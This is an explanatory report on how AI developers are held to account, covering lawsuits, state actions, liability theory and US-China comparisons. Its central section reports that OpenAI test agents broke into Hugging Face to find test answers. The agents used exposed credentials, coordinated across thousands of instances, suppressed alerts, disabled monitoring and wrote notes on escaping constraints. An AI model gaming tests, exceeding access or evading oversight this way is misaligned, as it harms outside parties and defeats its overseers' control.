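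Five months later, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The ban was a real change in conduct because it removed a central feature for all minors. The lawsuits were probably a major cause, though the company also faced questions from regulators and a Senate bill to keep minors away from such chatbots.

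Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had his chat history, so their complaint included details that plaintiffs normally get only through discovery. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had intervened. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, in addition to the protections for teenagers that it announced on the day of the Senate hearing.

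OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, it said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, had brought a dozen cases against OpenAI with other lawyers before adding four on 14 October 2026. California's courts have combined many of them in one proceeding. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. As of early December 2026, none of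 the death cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict.

### What the Musk trial made public

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He wanted Altman off the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Those damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

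After a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. Because Musk had missed a three-year deadline, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

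OpenAI won, but the case still forced its leaders to explain themselves under oath. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, including parts of depositions by Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two of the directors who had fired Altman in 2023. The evidence showed that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, held $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman. Brockman said at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Both men had sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, so the public had good reason to want to know how much they stood to gain from its commercial success.

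Sutskever also testified that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". When the board fired Altman, it told the public only that he was "not consistently candid". But lawyers can limit what a deposition reveals. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he is asked who has a copy of one document and replies "various lawyers". His attorney then instructs him not to share anything he had learned from his own lawyers about who else might have it.

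The jury also saw emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The evidence that comes out depends on what the parties are fighting about. Musk's lawyers were mainly interested in money, control and old promises, and had less reason to examine how OpenAI tests its models. In most cases the public sees far less. Judges routinely issue protective orders that keep discovery confidential unless a party files the material in open court or uses it at trial. Musk, who owns a competitor, could afford three weeks of trial and had no reason to spare OpenAI's reputation, but a bereaved family may have to accept a confidential settlement.

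### State attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won commitments from OpenAI without going to trial. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. OpenAI therefore needed both offices to accept its plan to make its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI abandoned a proposal to end the non-profit's control of the business.

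Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. In return, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

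The power to stop a release is more than most lawsuits could obtain, but its usefulness depends on who holds it. When the agreements took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although the committee's chair was not allowed to. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so a delay that hurt OpenAI would hurt the Foundation's finances. Outsiders cannot easily learn whether the committee has ever held up a model.

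A year later, other states sued OpenAI. Florida filed its suit in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

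The states' main claim is based on consumer protection laws, under which a state can generally win by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. It doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is one of the hardest problems in the families' cases. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which nobody could enforce when the company made it. In September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". If a company ignores them, an attorney general could make a similar argument.

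### Why plaintiffs lose or never sue

Some lawsuits fail because the plaintiff cannot show an injury that the court recognises. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of removing authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. In November 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, because the publishers had not shown that the removal caused them actual harm. State courts can have looser standing rules, and attorneys general can often sue without showing that they were injured themselves.

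Even people with an obvious injury generally have to prove that it would not have happened without the company's fault and that the company could have foreseen it. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have often treated it as an independent act that relieves others of liability. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal was to blame and could have used a different model. Chat records make it easier to show what a model contributed, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has none, because people run it on their own computers.

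AI companies also have two main legal defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information provided by others. It has stopped many suits against social media companies, and OpenAI raised it in the Raine case. That protection fits a user's post much better than text from the company's own model, and the law's main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. No appeals court appears to have settled the issue. The First Amendment may be the stronger defence, since Judge Conway left open whether chatbot output counts as speech, and the settlement ended her case before a higher court could consider the question. Even if the output does count as speech, families could still object to features that express no ideas, such as poor age checks.

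Many users have also agreed to terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid them from joining a class action. In September 2025 a mother told senators that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration and had argued that its terms limited its liability to $100. Children can often cancel contracts they have signed, and the terms do not normally bind attorneys general or bystanders who never used the product.

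A confidential settlement gets money to a family sooner than a trial would, but the next family to sue has to start again without the evidence from the first case. Class actions are more open because a judge has to approve the settlement terms in public, as happened with Anthropic's settlement.

Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. The *New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, and its case against OpenAI is almost three years old.

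### Harms that a company cannot pay for

Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a $2 billion precaution reduces the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, it saves society $5 billion, which is more than it costs. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution saves the company an average of only $1 billion. A company that cared only about its own costs would skip the precaution unless it had at least $200 billion to lose.

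Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and engage too much in dangerous activities, because somebody else bears part of the loss. The obstacles to suing weaken the incentive to take care even further. If victims of the $500 billion catastrophe had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would be worth $500 million to the company.

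Leading developers may have more to lose than the example assumes. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026. If a catastrophe would wipe out all of that value, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about $8.5 billion to the owners, so they should be willing to spend $2 billion on it. However, this incentive depends on investors abandoning the company, which they might not do if nobody could prove it was at fault. It also does little to compensate victims, because most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which a ruined company would not earn. The incentive is weakest for smaller developers, and for harms so large that even $852 billion would cover only a small part.

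### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem most directly. If the company had to insure itself for the full $500 billion, and the insurer set the price according to the risk, the precaution would cut the premium by about $5 billion, leaving the company $3 billion better off. Shavell later pointed out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the company's mistakes.

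Insurers have little data on AI catastrophes, and no single insurer could cover the losses from one. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The nuclear industry solved a similar problem by having reactor operators share the cost of an accident, but only because Congress also capped their total liability, currently at about $16 billion.

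Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability helps victims by sparing them from having to work out which safety test an engineer should have run. But it can make the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose the same $2 billion precaution cuts the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, and a court would consider it reasonable care.

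| Expected cost to a company with $100 billion | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3 billion in damages | $2 billion in damages plus $2 billion for the precaution |
| Negligence | $3 billion in damages | $2 billion for the precaution |

The company saves $1 billion by skipping the precaution under strict liability, but by taking it under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing. Shavell's 1986 paper reached the same general result. Negligence loses this advantage if courts cannot tell what reasonable care is, which is a serious difficulty in an industry that has few agreed standards and where companies hold most of the evidence. Strict liability therefore looks more useful for harms a developer can afford to pay for than for catastrophes.

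Punitive damages could make a company pay for catastrophic risks while it still has money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award them when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. In the example above, the company could not pay for $400 billion of the harm. If smaller accidents of the same kind were ten times as common as the catastrophe, a court would have to add $40 billion to the damages for each one to make up the shortfall.

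If one of those accidents had caused $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 400 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, and two honest experts might give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

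Congress is considering more modest changes. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced in autumn 2026 that they would introduce an AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that a company can face criminal penalties for hacking if its agents break into computers.

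Existing hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove when a company's AI agent did something no employee asked for. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that ordinary state tort law is flexible enough to cover many AI harms. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, and a right for consumers to sue developers under the federal hacking law. Several Republicans at the hearing were more concerned that new rules would help China catch up.

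The EU has gone further with a new product liability directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. These rules should help people in cases like the Raines', but they can't make a company pay more than it has.

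For harms on that scale, Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits because they apply before anyone is hurt and do not depend on what the company can pay. A rule requiring the $2 billion precaution would work as well on a company with $100 billion in assets as on one with $1 trillion. But the regulator would first have to know that the precaution was needed, and developers usually know more than regulators about their own models.

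## How did these checks work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. Legislators, journalists, outside evaluators, state officials and European regulators responded, but for more than two months, most of what they knew about events inside OpenAI came from records the company chose to share.

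| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the facts | Compulsion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Hugging Face | None | It closed the flaws and replaced stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible | OpenAI | None | It tightened controls on its research systems |
| Later that summer | Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models | Anthropic | None | It later widened its search for others |
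| 10 August | House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, due on 24 August | Company posts and news reports | None | OpenAI replied a week late, without its logs |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published reports | OpenAI's records | None | The public learned the scale of the event |
| 10 September | Senator Hawley's inquiry became public, with 16 questions due on 1 October | Mainly the August reports | None | No published answers so far |
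| 29 September | A nonprofit sued OpenAI | Mainly the August reports | None yet | No known ruling |
| About 30 September | California served a subpoena on OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | The state sued on 16 November |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee held a hearing | METR and other experts | None; Altman declined to attend | No new law |
| By 16 October | OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents | OpenAI | None known | Outsiders learned of other incidents |
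| October to December | The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies | Possible under EU law | Formal investigations may follow |

### Hugging Face went public first

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Instead, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to examine more than 17,000 recorded events.

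Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack. It said its own security team had noticed the activity, but that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. Staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face had its own evidence and had already contacted the authorities, though OpenAI might have gone public even without that pressure.

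OpenAI's first accounts were brief. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. In them, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

After the breach, OpenAI imposed strict controls on its research infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and shut down the unreleased prototype involved in the attack. It announced the first controls almost three weeks before the House Democrats wrote to it, so their letter can't have prompted those controls. Axios reported that the breach also led OpenAI to slow the release of a model. In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set out further plans to monitor models' written reasoning, test its security regularly and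 centralise its response to incidents. Outsiders cannot easily check whether these measures work.

Anthropic was also the main source of information about its own four incidents, and its first search missed one of them. If a developer's search misses a break-in and the victim doesn't notice it either, outsiders may never hear about it.

### How METR learned the scale of the attack

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave senators the clearest account of what the agents did. He testified on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which Painter called "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test.

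In their joint report, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, put the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. The two totals may cover different sets of experiments, but the figures for the message board and the attack are the same.

METR got its information because OpenAI invited it in. According to Redwood Research, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough use of its models to analyse the material quickly. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided a more complete set in mid-August (METR, 2026).

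The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposted the opening of the report. Redwood called the arrangement an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

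Hawley was less satisfied, complaining that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Both views are reasonable, because the investigators saw a great deal of what the agents did during one week but much less of what OpenAI's managers knew and decided.

For accountability, the managers' decisions matter at least as much as the agents' actions. A later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. An investigator would need internal messages and testimony from employees to learn who approved the restart and what warnings that person had seen, because transcripts of the agents' work cannot show either.

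### Did Congress learn only what the companies published?

The charge is mostly right about OpenAI's internal records. The letter of 10 August, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), cited company announcements and news stories, and OpenAI's reply pointed to material already public. At the hearing, Painter repeated figures that METR had published a month earlier. The five witnesses in Liu's account included a former OpenAI researcher but no current employees.

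But the companies involved did not all have the same interests. Hugging Face was the victim, and it disclosed facts in its notice before OpenAI had admitted anything. Journalists also found information that was not in the official announcements. In his letter, Casar asked about Reuters reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints. In late September, Axios reported that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the hearing, worried that many incidents might never become public.

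OpenAI did more than the law clearly required. It identified its own models within days, told other services about the accounts its models had entered, and gave outside investigators sensitive records. It had good reason to withhold some technical details, but much less reason to withhold records of who made which decisions.

Hawley asked for those records. Along with 16 questions, he demanded internal communications and the reasons for decisions by OpenAI's leaders. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. OpenAI said publicly that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. As of early December, neither side appears to have published answers to his questions. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a Democratic chair would have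 to take up the inquiry.

The incident also led members of Congress to propose new laws. On the day Hawley's inquiry became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Casar agreed to sponsor the House version. Hawley and Chris Murphy later announced their bill on liability for AI agents. Neither bill has become law.

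### A nonprofit sues in place of the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first lawsuit focused on the break-in. The group wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It is not seeking damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

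According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Whitmer said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. Hugging Face may have more to gain from working with OpenAI than from suing it.

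LASST must therefore show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident. This could be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that a group can sue under the same unfair-competition law if it diverted staff time to counter a harmful practice, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit. OpenAI could still argue that briefing people about a single event is different from countering a practice.

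LASST may also struggle to prove what OpenAI knew. Since January, California has barred defendants from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously. But the hacking law that LASST cites covers only someone who acts "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The best evidence would probably be in internal messages, which LASST could request in discovery. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have become public by early December.

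### California uses its own powers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand evidence without waiting for a lawsuit. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This is the clearest known use of legal compulsion over the break-in, but it may not be the first. Law360's headline, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, implies that someone else had already issued a subpoena.

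Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The state is also seeking civil penalties. The BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a state over the incident, although eight other states had cited the break-in in broader suits a month earlier.

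Florida's attorney general sought an even stronger remedy on 28 September, asking a judge to temporarily block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. No court appears to have granted the request, and a judge may hesitate to halt a company's main business before a trial.

Some of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. It is unclear how much comes from the subpoena. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified.

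The company has a point, because honest disclosure gives opponents evidence, while a competitor that keeps quiet may escape a lawsuit. If companies are sued mainly when they disclose incidents, they will disclose less. One remedy is to require every developer to report such incidents, so that no company gains by hiding them. California's current reporting law probably does not cover most break-ins that injure nobody.

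### Who decides what counts as an incident?

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the *Guardian*'s story did not explain what the 80 were. The 80 may include other companies' models or less serious events, so the two figures do not prove that OpenAI hid 61 cases.

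Without a shared definition or a public register, nobody outside a company can tell whether its list of cases is complete. OpenAI's list is also weak evidence that the company discloses cases promptly, since many were months old when it published them. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June.

### Europe could demand more

The European Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their agents' break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Some argue that the companies' tests fall under its research exemption, which covers work on models before they reach the market but not testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an attack on another company's servers took the test outside the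 exemption, or that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The companies could reply that they never intended to test anything in the real world.

In early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin that month. If the act applies, the Commission could demand the internal records that OpenAI did not give Casar, though it would not have to publish them.

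## Are American developers held to account more than Chinese ones?

American developers face far more public scrutiny than Chinese ones, but the Chinese government controls its developers more closely. American companies also score better on average for safety and transparency. But American companies differ more from one another than the two countries' averages do, so the average is a poor guide to any one company.

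People who want the United States to lead in AI often rely on some version of this argument:

1. American developers answer to Congress, independent scientists, a free press and the courts.
2. Chinese developers do not.
3. These checks make developers behave better.
4. American developers are therefore the safer ones.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, comes close to making the whole argument. Anthropic writes that the political system in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for that AI, which will help determine whether it is safe. It adds that Chinese labs' safety practices are weaker than American ones. Altman argued similarly in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in 2025, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and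 shortsighted" in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

All three have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, and Lutnick's department promotes American exports. This is a reason to check the facts behind the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulates public chatbots more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

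For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The first risks on the list are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. An American regulator would recognize others, including discrimination and the exposure of private information. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were also testing companies' models themselves.

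Since September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on AI companions, which took effect in July. They softened several parts of an earlier draft but strengthened its protection of children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). That protection applies to the whole industry, whereas in the United States, Character.AI and Meta each restricted similar products for teenagers after lawsuits and news stories.

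Chinese rules are much weaker on the dangers of frontier models. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company builds or uses but does not offer to the public, so a company would not need the CAC's approval for an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

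The government has also published a series of safety frameworks as guidance. The second, from September 2025, called for an "AI safety assessment system", according to an October commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A third followed in September 2026.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 others signed commitments to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do and set up internal safety bodies, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025). The commitments closely resemble those that leading developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a safety framework. An American company can break a voluntary promise just as easily, but reporters and state attorneys general are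 more likely to challenge the company for it.

### Answering to the state

The Chinese state can carry out all four steps of accountability. It can demand records, question executives, judge a company and punish it, often faster than American institutions can. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

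The state also has influence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations. A state-backed investor holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its directors. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support the country's intelligence work.

So the second premise is true only if "answer to" means answering to the public. Regulators in China work for a party that voters cannot remove, and they publish little of what they learn about companies. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released safety tests of 15 models from three companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks, but it anonymised most of the results. Customers therefore cannot use those results to choose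 between models, though the companies and the ministry can act on them.

Most of the people who write the standards also come from the state. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, leads a new national working group on AI safety standards. His deputies work for the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT, a police research institute and a government body that evaluates information security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). They are knowledgeable, and Zhou has asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but none of them works for a consumer group, a newspaper or any other organisation with a reason to embarrass the government.

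Political control also changes what "safety" means in China. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July report that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A model that passes a Chinese safety assessment may therefore be more likely to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but no more likely to refuse to help a hacker.

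American and Chinese companies also differ in how far they can resist their governments. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required software providers to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to its ability to find such flaws. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding concedes that the claim has some validity. But he adds that the rule is unclear about who must report, and he cites a study that cast doubt on whether the ministry could handle the volume of reports.

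The US government also wants early access to powerful models and can be heavy-handed, as when it suspended Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and gave up the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly refused its own military.

### Reporters, critics and courts in China

Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025 and the United States 57th. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2024, more than in any other country.

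Chinese journalists can still sometimes change what a technology company does. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food-delivery apps, Meituan and Ele.me, pushed riders to speed and run red lights. Within about a day, both companies promised to give riders more time, and in 2022 the government required platforms to protect delivery workers when designing such algorithms. *Renwu*'s story had as clear an effect as Reuters' report on Meta's chatbots.

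A few months later, police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who had organised other riders and posted videos about their conditions, and held him for almost a year. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped the record share sale of his company Ant Group, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Reporters and campaigners can press a company as long as the government tolerates it, and executives have good reason not to criticise the government.

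Employees of Chinese AI companies occasionally speak out. In July 2025, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models alleged that the team had passed off competitors' models as its own; Huawei denied copying. But there appears to be no Chinese equivalent of the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

Chinese courts hear ordinary claims against AI companies. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered one company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user who had received false information about a university from a chatbot. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. In *Garcia*, by contrast, an American judge let a claim proceed on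 the basis that a chatbot app was a product.

Plaintiffs in China have nothing like American discovery, so lawsuits there rarely reveal a company's internal records. China's leaders also openly reject judicial independence, and a judge is unlikely to rule against a developer that the Party wants to protect.

### What the measurements show

Four figures appear often in comparisons of the two countries' developers, or are the newest available. All four favour American companies to some degree.

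| Measure | Date | American companies | Chinese companies | Mistral (France) | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs that had published any safety evaluation | 2025 | No matching count | 3 of 13 | Not counted | Cited by Anthropic, a competitor |
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | September 2025 | 8% | 94% for DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not tested | CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department |
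| Transparency Index, out of 100 | December 2025 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, xAI 14 | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | 18 | Academics led by Stanford |
| AI Safety Index, where an A is 4.0 | July 2026 | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.33 | A nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk |

**Published evaluations.** In May 2026, while arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to its Chinese competitors, Anthropic cited a count in which 3 of 13 Chinese labs had published evaluations in 2025. It added that none of the 13 had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It gave no matching figure for American labs. The 13 probably include some labs well behind the frontier, so a fair comparison would have to include smaller American developers too. The count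 is useful evidence that most Chinese labs published very little, but it can't show how large the gap between the countries was.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The 94% jailbreak figure was for R1-0528, which resisted attacks better than the other two DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the choice of models favored the United States. Hansen (2025) points out in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* that CAISI left out xAI's Grok.

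Trump's AI action plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". Despite that pressure, CAISI has since published a more favourable result for a Chinese company.

### Newer tests give a mixed picture

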